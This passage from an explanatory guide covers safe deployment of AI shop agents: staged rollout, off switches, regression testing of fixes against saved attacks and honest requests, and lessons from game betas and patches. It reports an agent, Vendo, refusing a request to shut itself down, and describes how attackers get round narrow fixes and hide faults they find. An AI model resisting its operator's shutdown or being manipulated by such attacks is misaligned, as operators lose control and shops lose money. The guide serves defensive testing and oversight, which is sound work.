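In the third stage, the shop should choose from existing accounts. If it let in 5% of new accounts, an attacker would need to open only about 20 to get one with access. Invited customers tend to be friendly, so the second stage is better at finding honest requests that fail than at finding attacks. Testers should keep attacking throughout.

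Andon Labs is releasing its software in a similar way. Slashdot reports that in September 2026 it offered outsiders Pion, the platform behind its businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion can give an agent email, a telephone and access to banking. A waiting list limits how many businesses use such an agent, but each business still needs to limit which customers can reach it.

### Switching off a feature

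Staff find it hard to decide calmly during an attack, so the shop should decide in advance when to switch off a tool. It should do so at once if the tool has exposed private information, paid the wrong person or harmed someone outside the shop. For smaller losses, it can compare the money lost with the money the tool saves. The agent handles about 85 small refunds a day, each of which would take an employee four minutes. At $30 an hour, that saves $170 a day, so if a fault loses more than this each day, the shop should switch off the refund tool until someone fixes it.

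The off switch must work without the agent's cooperation. When a Fortune employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and return control to a human, it refused. This was arguably correct, since customers shouldn't be able to close a shop by asking, but the operator must be able to shut the agent down. The operator should also be able to turn off one tool at a time, so that customers can still ask about deliveries while staff handle refunds by hand.

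### Repairs that don't harm honest customers

A narrow fix is easy to get around. If the shop tells its agent never to buy a PlayStation, the next customer will ask for an Xbox. Requiring approval for anything outside the usual stock covers both requests without affecting customers who want crisps.

Before deploying a fix, staff should test it on two sets of saved conversations, one containing every attack that has worked and the other containing honest requests, particularly those that resemble attacks, such as a request from a customer whose card really has expired. They should run each conversation several times, because a model may answer the same message differently. They should also hide some attacks from whoever writes the fix. If the fix stops only the attacks that person saw, it probably matches the wording of those attacks instead of correcting the underlying fault.

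The shop should make one change at a time when it can, or it will have trouble telling which change helped, as Anthropic did. It can then give the repaired version to a tenth of customers for a few days and compare its refusals with those of the old version. In an emergency there is no time for this, which is another reason to switch off the tool first and repair it later.

### Beta tests and emergency patches

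Game companies have long done much of this through beta tests, in which players try an unfinished game before its release. Habitat's tests exposed robbery and random shootings, which its designers then had to address. But companies often erase everyone's progress when a beta ends, so a player who discovers how to duplicate gold has little to gain by doing it during the test and good reason to keep the method secret until launch. Thieves who find a fault in an agent during its trial have the same reason to wait. A reward for reporting the fault may change their minds, but only if it is worth more to them than the theft.

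Emergency patches from games carry over best to AI agents when they change the software around the agent. Once Valve let anyone end a long pause in Dota 2, players could no longer use pauses to hold up a match, whatever their reason. A cap on the refunds an agent can issue is just as dependable. Epic's quick fix for Darth Vader's swearing in Fortnite was less dependable, because players soon found ways around it. A patch to what an agent says tends to have the same weakness, because nobody can list every sentence that might lead to the same result.

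An agent can also change without its operator doing anything. A game's rules change only when its maker changes them, but most operators rent their model from a developer that regularly replaces it. A new version may resist old attacks but be vulnerable to new ones, or refuse customers whom the old one served. The shop should rerun both collections of conversations whenever the model changes, and go back to the second stage if the results are worse.
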